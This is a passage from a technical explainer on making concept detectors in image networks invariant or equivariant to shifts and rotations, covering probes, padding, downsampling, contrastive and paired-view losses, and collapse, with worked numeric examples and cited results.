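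Suppose the "wheel" scores for the four quarter turns of a picture are 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. Starting from the picture on its side gives the same scores in a different order, so averaging them gives all four pictures a score of 0.5. But if the threshold is also 0.5, that score doesn't show whether there is a wheel. Averaging has made the detector consistent without making it any better at finding wheels.

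Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest reading the average of a yes/no detector as the share of an image's versions in which the detector finds the concept. Here that is two out of four. It would help to report the spread as well, because a picture that scores 0.5 in every position has the same mean as this one, even though the detector is much more consistent on it. Taking the maximum, 0.9, would also be invariant and give a clear answer, but a single false alarm would then be enough to report the concept. If the detector wrongly reports a wheel 5% of the time in each of the four versions, independently, taking the maximum raises the false alarm rate to about 19%.

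Averaging over a large group takes a lot of computation, since every transformed copy has to go through the network. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested how many copies are needed, using heartbeat recordings and pictures of clothing. For each recording or picture, they drew random shifts without repeats and averaged the concept scores. Invariance rose steadily with the number of shifts and became perfect with the full set of 187 for heartbeats and 100 for clothing. It rose faster for concept activation regions, which have a curved boundary, than for linear probes. They recommend adding shifts until the invariance is good enough for the purpose.

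The proof covers the heartbeats, whose 187 wrap-around shifts form a group, but not the clothes, whose 100 shifts do not quite form one. An exact guarantee for the clothes would require all 2,304 wrap-around shifts of the padded 48 by 48 picture.

If the scores over 100 shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean of 25 chosen at random typically differs from the mean of all 100 by about 0.05. An error of that size is acceptable for a score of 0.8 but not for one of 0.52.

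For a linear probe on an exactly equivariant layer, the score of a rotated copy is v · ρ(g)h(x), so averaging the directions ρ(g)ᵀv once and using the resulting probe gives the same result as averaging the scores for each image. The "edge" probe, with weights of 0.6 for vertical edges and 0.4 for horizontal edges, becomes a probe with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The picket fence, which scored 0.62 upright and 0.48 on its side, now scores 0.55 in both positions. Likewise, averaging a standard probe over all wrap-around shifts of the grid produces a pooled probe.

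The shortcut also shows how averaging can make a probe useless. The probe for "more vertical than horizontal" has weights of 1 and −1. Averaging the probe over the quarter turns gives (0, 0), so every picture scores zero.

Crabbé and van der Schaar prefer explanations that are invariant by design, then averaging. For concept probes, they think averaging may often be the best available option, because neither linear probes nor concept activation regions are invariant on their own.

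### Downsampling breaks exact shifts

Pooling guarantees an invariant score only if the feature maps shift exactly with the image. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, prove that this condition is sufficient and explain why most networks don't meet it. To save computation, a network repeatedly keeps only some positions in its feature maps, typically every other row and column. If it keeps the even positions, a detector that responds only to a wheel exactly at the centre of its field of view will respond to a wheel centred on an even pixel but miss one centred on an odd pixel, so the channel sum changes when the picture moves by one pixel.

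*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example with a row of pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Max-pooling takes the largest value in each pair and returns (0, 1, 0, 1). If the row shifts by one pixel, with wrap-around, the pairs change and the result is (1, 1, 1, 1). The sum, which is all a pooled probe can use, doubles from 2 to 4.

Shifts by an even number of pixels cause no trouble in this example, because they move the row by whole pairs. Each further downsampling step doubles the number of pixels that a shift must be a multiple of. After five steps, as in the VGG network that Zhang examined, the guarantee holds only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. Azulay and Weiss give a factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, which means exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

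They also measured the effect on 1,000 photographs. Shifting a picture by one pixel changed the predicted label in up to 30% of cases, depending on the network and how they made the shift. For one version of ResNet50, the label changed in about 6% of cases when they moved the crop window within a larger photograph, and in 20% when they pasted a shrunken photograph onto a black background and moved it. ResNet50 averages each channel over all positions just before its classifier, so averaging at the end evidently did not prevent the changes.

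Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on a network's inner layers and found that a one-pixel shift changed the predicted label less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones. This is a problem for concept probes because analysts usually probe the deeper layers for objects such as wheels.

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before discarding samples. Zhang keeps the max operation but evaluates it at every position, blurs the result and then discards positions. The row of pixels now gives (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) before the shift and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) after it. The values still differ, but both sets sum to 3, so a pooled probe gives the same score.

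Azulay and Weiss prove that this works whenever interpolating between the remaining values can rebuild the discarded ones. That requires at least two samples for each cycle of the finest pattern in the feature map. Blurring removes patterns too fine to meet this requirement.

Real networks meet this condition only approximately. In ResNet50, the strongest of Zhang's three blurs made two shifted copies of a photograph receive the same label 2.1 percentage points more often. The three blurs also improved accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) argue in *Alias-Free Convnets* that no earlier version of this approach removes the problem completely, and they redesign the network's nonlinear steps as well as its downsampling. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) change only how the network chooses which positions to keep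 when downsampling. Michaeli and colleagues point out that this makes the final output exactly invariant to wrap-around shifts by whole pixels but does not guarantee equivariant inner layers. A probe on an inner layer would therefore still need its own test.

Downsampling may also partly explain why adding pooling layers helped Kauderer-Abrams's digit networks so little. Those layers kept one value from each block of four positions, and the next layer gave every remaining position its own weights.

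### Padding tells the network where things are

A network can lose exact invariance even without downsampling. A filter centred on the edge of a picture extends past it, and most networks fill in the missing pixels with zeros. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that filters can use this border to detect absolute position.

If a filter copies each pixel in a row of four one place to the left, the row (0, 0, 0, 3) becomes (0, 0, 3, 0), which sums to 3. The row (3, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), which sums to 0, because the bright pixel has moved out of the picture. The channel sum therefore depends on where the bright pixel was, so a pooled probe on this channel would be sensitive to position even though it applies the same weights everywhere.

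When a filter moves a pixel past the edge of the image, wrap-around padding keeps it by bringing it back on the other side, as (0, 0, 0, 3). Full convolution, which Kayhan and van Gemert recommend, instead enlarges the output enough to hold everything the filter moves past the edge.

They compared these options on pictures of a red and a green block, and the task was to identify which block was on the left. In the training pictures, red was on the left whenever the blocks were near the top, and green was on the left whenever they were near the bottom. A network could solve the task either by comparing the blocks' horizontal positions or by checking their height. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it. The networks took the maximum of each channel over all positions before classifying, which in theory discards position.

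| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Padding with zeros | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With zero padding or no padding, the networks relied almost entirely on height. With wrap-around padding or full convolution, they could not use height, and their accuracy was the same on both test sets. Wrap-around padding did worse than full convolution because it can join opposite edges of a picture, creating arrangements that were not in the original.

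Each layer carries information from the border further inwards, so the effect extends beyond the edges. Kayhan and van Gemert placed small photographs in one of two corners of a black square and surrounded the square with a black border of increasing width. ResNet-18 could still learn to identify the corner when the border was 128 pixels wide. In a standard 224 by 224 picture, every pixel is within 112 pixels of an edge.

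This may explain a puzzling result with pooled probes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes for "building" often drew evidence from the upper corners of the image, possibly as a sign of open sky. Pooled probes did this much less, but some still did. Their weights cannot favour a corner, so the channels must respond differently there. The researchers suspect padding but did not test it, for example by repeating the experiment on a network with full convolution.

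Kayhan and van Gemert accept that a network should use position in the image when it really distinguishes the classes, and they note that photographs tend to show sofas at the bottom and sky at the top.

### Layers that are equivariant by design

Crabbé and van der Schaar's small network for clothing images is exactly shift-invariant because it uses wrap-around padding and no downsampling. Avoiding downsampling is practical for small images but not for large ones. If ResNet50's final stage kept the full 224 by 224 grid instead of reducing it to 7 by 7, it would have 1,024 times as many activations.

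The right padding isn't enough for rotations, because an ordinary network has rotated versions of its filters only if training happens to produce them. Cohen and Welling introduced networks that apply every learned filter in all four quarter-turn orientations. In the network with two edge detectors, training would learn only the vertical filter, and the network would rotate it to get the horizontal one. The two detectors are then exact rotated copies, so the analyst knows in advance that a quarter turn swaps their outputs. Averaging over orientations and positions gives a layer on which every concept probe is invariant.

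Downsampling can also break equivariance. In a 4 by 4 grid, suppose the network keeps rows and columns 0 and 2. A quarter turn moves the corner at row 0, column 0 to row 0, column 3, which the network discards. In a 5 by 5 grid with rows and columns 0, 2 and 4 kept, a quarter turn moves every kept position to a kept position, so the layer stays equivariant. Small choices like these determine whether a network designed for rotations is exactly invariant or only approximately so, like the WideResNets that Crabbé and van der Schaar tested.

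### Costs and guarantees

| Method | What it guarantees | Extra cost | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled probe | Same score if the feature maps shift exactly | None | Explanation |
| Averaging scores over a group | Same score for every member of the group, on any network | One run of the network per member | Explanation |
| Averaging a linear probe's direction | Same score on an exactly equivariant layer | One short calculation | Explanation |
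| Blurring before downsampling | Nothing exact, but smaller changes under shifts | A little computation, and retraining | Model |
| Wrap-around padding | No position information from the border | Retraining, and some unnatural edges | Model |
| Full convolution | No position information from the border | Retraining, about 15% slower for ResNet-50 | Model |
| Filters in all four orientations | Equivariance to quarter turns if downsampling preserves it | More computation per filter, and retraining | Model |

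For a finished network and a concept such as "wheel", a pooled probe is a sensible default because it needs no extra computation and was slightly more accurate in the only large comparison above. If the score must also stay the same under quarter turns, averaging over four copies is practical. Neither method changes the classifier's predictions, except in a concept bottleneck model, where the label depends on the concept scores.

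## Training concepts to be invariant with extra loss terms

Pooling and averaging make a concept detector invariant without changing the underlying network. Someone who is still training the model can instead add a term to its loss (the quantity that training minimises) that rises whenever turning the fire engine changes its "wheel" score. But an encoder can also satisfy this term in useless ways, such as by giving every picture the same scores or shrinking all its scores towards zero.

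### What the label loss leaves open

A model can predict labels well and still have badly wrong concept scores, if different scores lead to the same label. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, demonstrate this with a model that watches ultrasound videos of the heart. Its two concepts are the volume of the left ventricle when full and its volume after contracting. From these it computes the ejection fraction (EF), the percentage of blood that the ventricle pumps out:

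EF = 100 · (V_full − V_contracted) / V_full.

Volumes of 100 and 40 millilitres give an ejection fraction of 60%, but so do volumes of 2 and 0.8 millilitres.

Their proposition covers any group of changes τ to the concept scores c that leaves the output F unchanged, so that F(τ(c)) = F(c). The loss depends on the scores only through the output, so c and τ(c) always have the same loss. Training on the output can therefore determine the scores only up to a change from the group. For the ejection fraction, these changes multiply both volumes by the same positive number.

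Han and Kim compared training on the ejection fraction alone with training that also penalised errors in the volumes. The table gives results for 1,276 test videos, in which the real full volumes had a standard deviation of 45.7 ml.

| Training | Average EF error (points) | Average error in full volume | Standard deviation of predicted full volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF only | 6.9 | 89.8 ml | 0.1 ml |
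| EF and volumes in ml | 7.3 | 25.8 ml | 22.5 ml |

Without the volume term, the model predicted a full volume between 1.6 and 2.0 ml for every heart. Its ejection fractions were still about as accurate as those of a model with no concepts, which had an error of 7.1. The contracted volumes were also far too small, but their correlation with the real ones was 0.63. They probably correlated because the full volume was nearly constant, so the predicted ejection fraction depended almost entirely on the contracted volume, and weak hearts tend to have large contracted volumes.

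An earlier version of the model had an extra penalty on errors in the ratio of the two volumes. That ratio equals 1 − EF/100, where EF is the ejection fraction, so the penalty repeated the ejection fraction loss. A loss term that stays the same when both volumes are rescaled cannot fix their scale. The term in millilitres mostly fixed it, although the predicted volumes still varied only half as much as the real ones, and increasing the term's weight did not help. These results come from one dataset, with two or three training runs per setting.

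The group in this proposition acts on concept scores, not on images, and Han and Kim did not rotate any videos. But their reasoning also shows why training on correctly labelled rotated images may not make concepts invariant. For example, the network with two edge detectors outputs the larger of its two scores. It could use encoder A, which returns the scores in the usual order, or encoder B, which always puts the larger one first. For the picket fence, both encoders return (0.9, 0.2). After a quarter turn, A returns (0.2, 0.9) and B still returns (0.9, 0.2). The network outputs 0.9 in every case, so the label loss is the same with either encoder, although only B's scores are invariant.

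The number of outputs also affects whether invariant outputs require invariant concept scores. If a linear layer computes four outputs from 21 concept scores, the scores can change in at least 17 independent ways without changing any output. With 112 concepts and 200 outputs, as in the bird model of Koh and colleagues, there may be no such changes, in which case exactly invariant outputs would require invariant concept scores. In practice, though, a classifier only has to give the correct class the highest output, so the scores can still change somewhat.

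### Augmentation, constraints and penalties

The simplest way to encourage invariance is augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training images and gives each copy the same label as its original. In *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, Duan and Montúfar (2025) compare augmentation with a constraint that allows only invariant functions and with a penalty on the part of the function that is not invariant. They study linear networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network computes Wx for a single matrix W. For a group generated by one transformation with matrix ρ, such as the quarter turn, W is invariant exactly when W(I − ρ) = 0, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is λ‖W(I − ρ)‖².

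A made-up example with two pixels shows how the three methods differ. The transformation swaps the pixels p1 and p2, and the concept score is a·p1 + b·p2, which is invariant when a = b. The training set contains the picture (1, 0) with a target score of 1 and the picture (0, 1) with a target of 0.6. The second picture is the first with its pixels swapped, so if the concept is invariant, at least one target must be wrong.

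Ordinary training gives a = 1 and b = 0.6. With augmentation, each picture appears in both versions, and the best fit is a = b = 0.8. A constraint that a = b gives the same answer. A penalty of μ(a − b)² leaves a gap between the weights:

a − b = 0.4 / (1 + 2μ).

The gap is 0.13 for μ = 1 and 0.02 for μ = 10, and it never reaches zero for any finite μ.

Duan and Montúfar prove this pattern for linear networks trained with squared error, even when a narrow middle layer limits what the network can compute. Augmentation with the whole group has the same best solution as the constraint if the transformations preserve distances between images, as quarter turns do. The best solution under the penalty approaches this same solution as λ grows.

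They also trained a two-layer linear network on 1,000 handwritten digits, excluding nines, and on copies of those digits rotated by quarter turns. With augmentation, the part of W that was not invariant first grew and then shrank towards zero. With the penalty, it levelled off above zero. The constraint needed the least computation, since augmentation used four times as many images and about four times as many weights.

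These guarantees do not carry over to ordinary image networks, which are not linear and usually use a different loss. Duan and Montúfar cite experiments by Moskalev and colleagues (2023) in which the invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated quickly as the data moved away from the training set, while a penalty kept the invariance error low. Duan and Montúfar's own tests suggest that nonlinear networks can learn invariance from augmentation if they have enough data, but that this is harder for more flexible networks. In concept models, augmentation also acts on the output, so it may still let the scores of encoders like A change.

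### The paired-view loss and collapse

A more direct approach is to compare the concept scores of an image with those of its transformed copy. The paired-view loss is the average of

‖h(x) − h(gx)‖²

over the training images x and transformations g. If the upright fire engine has scores of 0.9 for "wheel" and 0.8 for "ladder", and the turned one has 0.7 and 0.8, the loss for this pair is 0.2² = 0.04. Training adds the paired-view loss to the label loss, multiplied by a weight that sets how much it counts. It would favour encoder B over encoder A, whose loss on the fence and its quarter turn is 0.98.

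An encoder trained only on the paired-view loss can reach a loss of zero by giving every image the same scores, such as (0.5, 0.5). This failure is called collapse. The label loss usually prevents complete collapse, because a model cannot use concept scores that never change to tell a fire engine from a lake. But one concept can still collapse while the model uses the others to classify images.

The label loss also does not stop the scores from shrinking. As with the stability ratio, a self-explaining network can divide all its concept scores by 10 and multiply all its relevances by 10. This leaves the predictions and the stability penalty unchanged but cuts the paired-view loss by a factor of 100, so the model looks far more invariant than it is. This rescaling would not change the normalised variance of Quiroga and colleagues.

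Human concept labels prevent both failures. If half of the images contain a wheel and the labels are 0 and 1, a constant "wheel" score has an average squared error of at least 0.25. But if every transformed copy also has a correct label, the paired-view loss adds less, because fitting the labels already brings the scores of an image and its copy together. If both scores are within 0.1 of the same label, they differ by at most 0.2. The paired-view loss is more useful for the many unlabelled images.

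Without concept labels, training can require each concept's score to vary across images. One version penalizes a concept when the standard deviation of its scores over a batch of training images falls below a chosen minimum. This minimum can be too high for rare concepts. For example, a concept present in 5% of images, with scores of 0 and 1, has a standard deviation of only 0.22. A minimum of 0.4 would push the encoder to raise that concept's score in images that do not contain it.

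Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *C-SENN*, use a related term from a method called Barlow Twins. Let R_jk be the correlation between concept j on the original images and concept k on their altered copies. The term is

Σ_j (1 − R_jj)² + λ Σ_{j≠k} R_jk².

The first sum is small when each concept's scores for an image and its copy match. The second is small when different concepts are uncorrelated, which prevents the encoder from learning the same concept 21 times. In Sawada and Nakamura's printed formula, R_jk does not subtract each concept's average score, so a concept that scores 0.5 on every image has R_jj = 1 and gets no penalty from the first sum. Only the second sum penalises it, for its overlap with the other concepts. Subtracting the averages first would fix this.

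Requiring concepts to be uncorrelated also has a drawback. "Wheel" and "headlight" often appear in the same photographs, so correct scores for both would be correlated. The penalty would lead the encoder to learn other concepts, which might be harder to name.

### Why an invariant encoder cannot rebuild the image

Self-explaining networks commonly prevent collapse by training a decoder D to rebuild the image from its concept scores. This conflicts directly with invariance. If h(gx) = h(x), the decoder receives the same scores for both images and must return the same picture, D, for both. Its two squared errors then satisfy

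‖D − x‖² + ‖D − gx‖² = 2‖D − (x + gx)/2‖² + ‖x − gx‖²/2.

The first term on the right is zero when D is the average of the two images, and no decoder can remove the second. The errors therefore add up to at least ‖x − gx‖²/2.

For the white stroke that moves one pixel sideways, ‖x − gx‖² is 40, so the two errors add up to at least 20. The best single picture shows two strokes side by side at half brightness, and its error is 10 for each original. With ten separate positions, the best picture has ten strokes at a tenth of full brightness, and its error is 18 for each original. An entirely black picture has an error of 20, so with ten positions, knowing that the image contains a stroke reduces the decoder's error by only 2.

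The bound applies only to exact invariance, so an encoder can also get around it by being almost invariant. Suppose it changes one score by 0.01 when the stroke moves. The paired-view loss is then only 0.0001, but a decoder can still use the difference to put the stroke in the right place. The two pictures are 6.3 apart, so the decoder's output would have to change more than 600 times as much as its input. Adding a little random noise to the scores during training would drown out such a small signal.

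There are several ways to avoid the conflict:

- Drop the decoder and prevent collapse by another method.
- Train the decoder to produce a standard version of the image, such as the stroke in the centre. This requires knowing how each training image differs from the standard one.
- Count the rebuilt picture as correct if it matches any transformed copy of the image.
- Give the decoder a second set of numbers for position, angle and other details, so that the concept scores need not contain them.

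*ConceptVAE* (2025) takes the last approach for ultrasound images of the heart. Its decoder receives both concepts and a "style" code. The style code could carry everything needed to rebuild the image and leave the concepts meaningless, so the model also has a consistency loss, which compares the concept probabilities for an image with those for a transformed copy. The transformations include rotation, shift, shear, zoom, blur and changes of contrast, applied relative to a randomly chosen point in the image.

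To discourage collapse, the target probabilities come from a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the encoder, not from the current one. This prevents a feedback loop in which the encoder is trained to match its own changing outputs. But the consistency loss is still zero if both encoders collapse and assign probability 1 to the same concept for every image, so the model also depends on the rebuilding loss to make its concepts informative.

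In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained their model, BotCL, either with a decoder, which rebuilds the image, or with a contrastive loss, which compares the concept scores of different images. The table gives the accuracy of the predicted labels, which provides some evidence on when rebuilding helps.

| Dataset | Rebuilding loss | Contrastive loss |
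|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| CUB birds | 69.3% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 72.0% | 79.5% |
| Artificial images of shapes | 78.5% | 99.8% |

Rebuilding was slightly better only for the digits, whose parts have predictable positions. A 7, for instance, almost always has a sharp corner at the top right. Wang and colleagues conclude that rebuilding is useful only when concepts are strongly tied to position. This fits the bound above, but invariance cannot be the whole explanation, because BotCL also pushes its scores towards 0 or 1, and 50 such scores contain far too little information to rebuild a photograph. A self-explaining network, which also has a decoder but does not restrict its scores this way, reached 98.4% on the artificial shapes.

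### Contrastive learning step by step

Contrastive learning replaces the decoder with a comparison between images. The encoder has to give an image and its transformed copy similar scores while keeping them different from the scores of other images. For one training image, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Make a transformed copy of the image, called the positive.
2. Choose some other images, called negatives.
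3. Compute the concept scores of all of them.
4. Measure the similarity between the scores of the original and those of every other image. Cosine similarity is a common choice.
5. Divide each similarity by a number τ, called the temperature, and take the exponential.
6. Divide the positive's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. The loss is minus the logarithm of this share.

If s⁺ is the similarity to the positive and s₁, …, s_n are the similarities to the negatives, the loss is

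L = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_n/τ)) ].

Suppose τ is 0.5 and there are two negatives, a lake and a dog, each with a similarity of 0.1 to the fire engine. Each contributes exp(0.2) = 1.22 to the sum. If the turned fire engine has a similarity of 0.9, it contributes exp(1.8) = 6.05. Its share is 6.05/8.49 = 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. If its similarity is only 0.4, its share falls to 0.48 and the loss rises to 0.74.

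A collapsed encoder gives every pair of images a similarity of 1. The positive's share is then one third and the loss is ln 3, or about 1.10, which is higher than in either of these cases. Shrinking all the scores does not lower the loss, because cosine similarity does not depend on their overall size.

Negatives that contain the same concepts as the original can make the loss penalize a good encoder. Suppose a second fire engine replaces the lake, and the encoder correctly gives it a similarity of 0.9 to the first. The loss is now 0.79, even though the original and its turned copy also have a similarity of 0.9. This loss is higher than the 0.74 for the encoder that matched the copy badly, so training would push the two fire engines apart.

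Using class labels to treat all fire engines as positives solves this problem. But a bicycle would still be a negative, even though it also has wheels. Treating a whole class as alike can also erase differences within it, such as whether a ladder is visible.

### What the contrastive concept models made invariant

Contrastive concept models differ in which images they treat as alike, and most of their published tests do not measure invariance to shifts or rotations.

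BotCL compares different photographs instead of an image and its transformed copy. It rescales each concept score from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, multiplies two images' scores for each concept, and adds up the products. The loss encourages this sum to be high if the images belong to the same class and low otherwise. The only augmentation is a random left-right flip. No loss term compares an image with its own mirror image, but a flipped image's concept scores are still trained to resemble those of other images in its class, which indirectly encourages invariance to flips.

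Sawada and Nakamura train an encoder with a contrastive loss that compares an image with an altered copy. The images are street scenes from a driving dataset. An object detector draws boxes around cars, traffic lights and other objects, and white noise replaces everything outside the boxes in the copy. This teaches the encoder to ignore the background but not the objects' positions, which are the same in both images. The loss also treats scenes with the same label as alike.

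Sawada and Nakamura's model predicts whether the car can go forward, stop, turn right or turn left. Its average F1 score was 0.618, compared with 0.539 for their earlier self-explaining network and 0.610 for a concept bottleneck model trained with human concept labels. The heat maps of its concepts covered smaller parts of the scene, such as traffic lights. But the concepts correlated only weakly with the dataset's 21 human-labelled ones. Sawada and Nakamura see this as a possible source of new insights, though it also means someone has to work out what each concept stands for.

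The model in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) is the closest match to the paired-view idea. It is meant to learn concepts that remain useful when the model moves from one kind of image to another, such as from clip art to photographs.

Their base model extends the self-explaining network. A small network combines the concept scores and relevances into a prediction, while another predicts the label from the scores alone, which favours concepts useful for prediction. The final output is a weighted sum of the two predictions. A decoder rebuilds the image, which still conflicts with making the concepts invariant.

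Sinha and colleagues then add three loss terms. The contrastive term compares an image with its transformed copies and with copies of other images, at a temperature of 0.5. A "grounding" term pulls each image's scores towards a class average taken from both kinds of image. A "fidelity" term makes the scores of images from the same class more alike.

Sinha and colleagues use the transformations from SimCLR, a contrastive learning method, with a software library's default settings. They do not list the transformations or say whether rotations are included. The original SimCLR used random crops, colour changes and blur.

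Crops are risky because requiring equal concept scores for an image of a fire engine and a crop that leaves out the wheels would train the encoder to predict wheels that are not in the image. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that this kind of error already occurs. When the researchers covered the relevant object, several bottleneck models still predicted the concept with high confidence, while the confidence of a model trained with their proposed loss dropped substantially.

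Sinha and colleagues tested their model on four collections: handwritten and photographed digits, VisDA (12 classes, as 3D renderings and photographs), DomainNet (126 classes in four styles) and Office-Home (65 classes in four styles). In each test, they trained the model on many images in one style and a few in another, then measured its accuracy on the second style. The table shows their published results, averaged over all the pairs of styles tested in each collection.

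| Collection | Ordinary network | Base model | With grounding | With grounding and contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 52.3% | 48.7% | 57.3% | 58.3% |
| VisDA | 64.6% | 64.4% | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| DomainNet | 60.0% | 58.3% | 59.9% | 60.7% |
| Office-Home | 66.2% | 66.1% | 65.6% | 67.3% |

The contrastive loss added 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points to the version with grounding, but it may not help much alone. In an experiment on Office-Home, setting the grounding weight to zero while keeping the contrastive loss gave an average of 66.1%, the same as the base model. A grounding weight ten times the usual one gave 64.6%, probably because it forced the images of each class to have almost identical scores. The tables give no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

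The paper also measures "concept fidelity", the overlap between the concepts found in two images of the same class. Fidelity is the number of concepts present in both images divided by the number present in either. On VisDA photographs, it was 0.48 for the original self-explaining network, 0.74 for the base model and 0.81 with grounding, with or without the contrastive loss. The contrastive loss is the only term that uses transformed copies of images, but adding it changed fidelity by at most 0.02 on any of the four collections.

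High fidelity is also easy to achieve without useful concepts. Sinha and colleagues set the number of concepts equal to the number of classes. If each concept stood for one class, fidelity would be perfect for correctly classified images, but each explanation would only repeat the predicted class. Their example images suggest that some concepts are broader, such as one for round faces that responds to both alarm clocks and rotary telephones. Neither fidelity nor accuracy on a new style measures whether a concept keeps its score when an image is rotated.

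### Predicting the rotation from concept scores

Rotation can also be used to train concept scores to vary with an image's orientation. Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, rotate each training image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and add a small classifier, or head, that predicts the angle from the concept scores. The head's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct angle.

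If the concept scores were invariant, the head would receive the same numbers for all four versions of an image. Its best option would be to give each angle a probability of one quarter, for an accuracy of 25% and an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Any lower loss requires at least one score to change when the image rotates, so the term rewards concepts that record orientation. Not every concept has to do so, since a single score with a different value for each angle could identify the angle while the others stayed the same.

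In the rest of the model, an ordinary network predicts the label, and a single extra layer computes the concept scores from the same activations. A second classifier predicts the label from those scores alone, and one loss term penalizes disagreement between its predictions and the main network's. A decoder also rebuilds the image from these scores. Rebuilding and rotation prediction work together because both need scores that record which way up the object is.

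Sarkar and colleagues trained the model with and without the rotation head on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, CUB (photographs of birds) and AwA2 (photographs of animals). "Accuracy from concepts" is the accuracy of the second classifier, which takes only the concept scores as input.

| Dataset | Main accuracy, no rotation head | Main accuracy, rotation head | Accuracy from concepts, no rotation head | Accuracy from concepts, rotation head |
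|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.68% | 91.28% | 90.86% | 90.93% |
| ImageNet | 65.09% | 64.84% | 58.73% | 60.28% |
| AwA2 | 81.04% | 79.89% | 79.29% | 79.77% |
| CUB birds | 63.05% | 61.93% | 61.49% | 61.81% |

Predicting rotations made the concepts slightly more informative about the label on every dataset and the main predictions slightly less accurate. The largest gain, 1.55 points on ImageNet, is uncertain because two other tables give 59.73% instead of 58.73% for the model without the head. With that figure, the gain would be 0.55 points. Sarkar and colleagues do not report how accurately the head identified the angle, so the size of the change in the scores is unknown.

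The rotation head is useful when orientation is part of the concept, as in "horizontal stripes" or "upright dog", or when a model must detect a sideways X-ray. It also discourages collapse, since constant scores leave its loss at 1.39. To tell whether a dog is upside down, a network has to learn something about heads and legs, which may be why the concepts became more informative.

A rotation-prediction loss is unsuitable for a "wheel" score that should stay the same when the image is rotated. A model that needs both invariant concepts and concepts that change with rotation could divide its scores into two groups, applying a paired-view loss to the invariant ones and using only the others as input to the rotation head.

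### Bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders

It is unclear how widely such losses are used in concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders, but a method for general image encoders might transfer to them. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) proposes two losses for making an encoder's output the same for every augmented copy of an image. One is an "anchored" squared error, which penalizes the difference between each copy's output and a target computed from the original image. If these targets are fixed and differ between images, the anchor also prevents collapse, because an encoder that gives every image the same output cannot match them.

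For a bottleneck model, the targets could be the concept scores that the trained model gives to upright images. The new encoder would learn to give the rotated copies the same scores. It would also learn any mistakes in those targets, such as a "wheel" score that actually responds to roads.

Adding a paired-view loss to a sparse autoencoder would bring back the rebuilding conflict. The autoencoder of Stevens and colleagues rebuilds a network's activations instead of the pixels. If the activations are a for the original image and a′ for its rotated copy, and both receive the same scores, the two squared rebuilding errors must add up to at least ‖a − a′‖²/2. This bound is zero on an exactly invariant layer, where a and a′ are equal. On an ordinary layer, which usually records some information about orientation, the autoencoder must either rebuild the activations less accurately or keep some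 scores that change with rotation. Equivariant sparse autoencoders keep such scores and make them change in a known way.

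## Equivariance: keeping the concept while its position or direction changes

A chest X-ray model with a perfectly invariant "nodule" score gives the same 0.9 whether the nodule is at the top left of the image or the bottom right. This is enough to decide whether the patient needs more tests, but a surgeon also has to know where the nodule is. Direction can matter just as much, since a driver who knows only that a road sign contains an arrow does not know which way to turn. An equivariant model can keep the strength of the concept the same when the image moves or turns, while the concept's position or direction changes by a known rule.

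### What an invariant score loses

Suppose a model has four arrow scores, one for each direction. An arrow pointing up gives (0.9, 0, 0, 0), and the same arrow after a quarter turn gives (0, 0.9, 0, 0). As with the two edge detectors, the largest score is invariant, and its place in the list gives the direction. A model that keeps only the value of the largest score cannot recover the direction.

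Lost information also makes a model harder to explain. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, argue that explaining a layer includes explaining what it discards. Their method takes one set of the layer's activations, generates several plausible versions of the missing details, and turns each version into an image. The layer has kept the features that stay the same across the images and discarded those that vary.

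Equivariance also avoids the conflict between invariance and rebuilding the image, because the decoder still receives the object's orientation. Kouzelis, Kakogeorgiou and colleagues (2025), in *EQ-VAE*, show this with an encoder E that compresses an image into a small grid of numbers. They wanted the grid to turn whenever the image turns. When they penalised the difference between gE(x) and E(gx) directly, the encoder collapsed to a constant. They then turned the grid, decoded it and compared the result with the turned image:

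loss = rebuilding error between gx and D(gE(x)).

A constant grid cannot rebuild different images, so this loss discourages collapse. After five epochs of extra training, the encoder still rebuilt images well, and an image generator that used its grids learned about seven times faster. The numbers in these grids are not named concepts, but the same loss could apply to a grid of concept scores.

### Four latents for one arrow

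In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, one concept that can appear in several orientations may take up several latents, each consisting of a score and the direction it multiplies. For example, suppose that in a layer with two activations, an upright arrow of strength 0.8 produces the activations (0.8, 0), and each anticlockwise quarter turn of the image multiplies the activations by the matrix M with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

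| Turn | Activations | Ordinary autoencoder | One latent and M |
|---|---|---|---|
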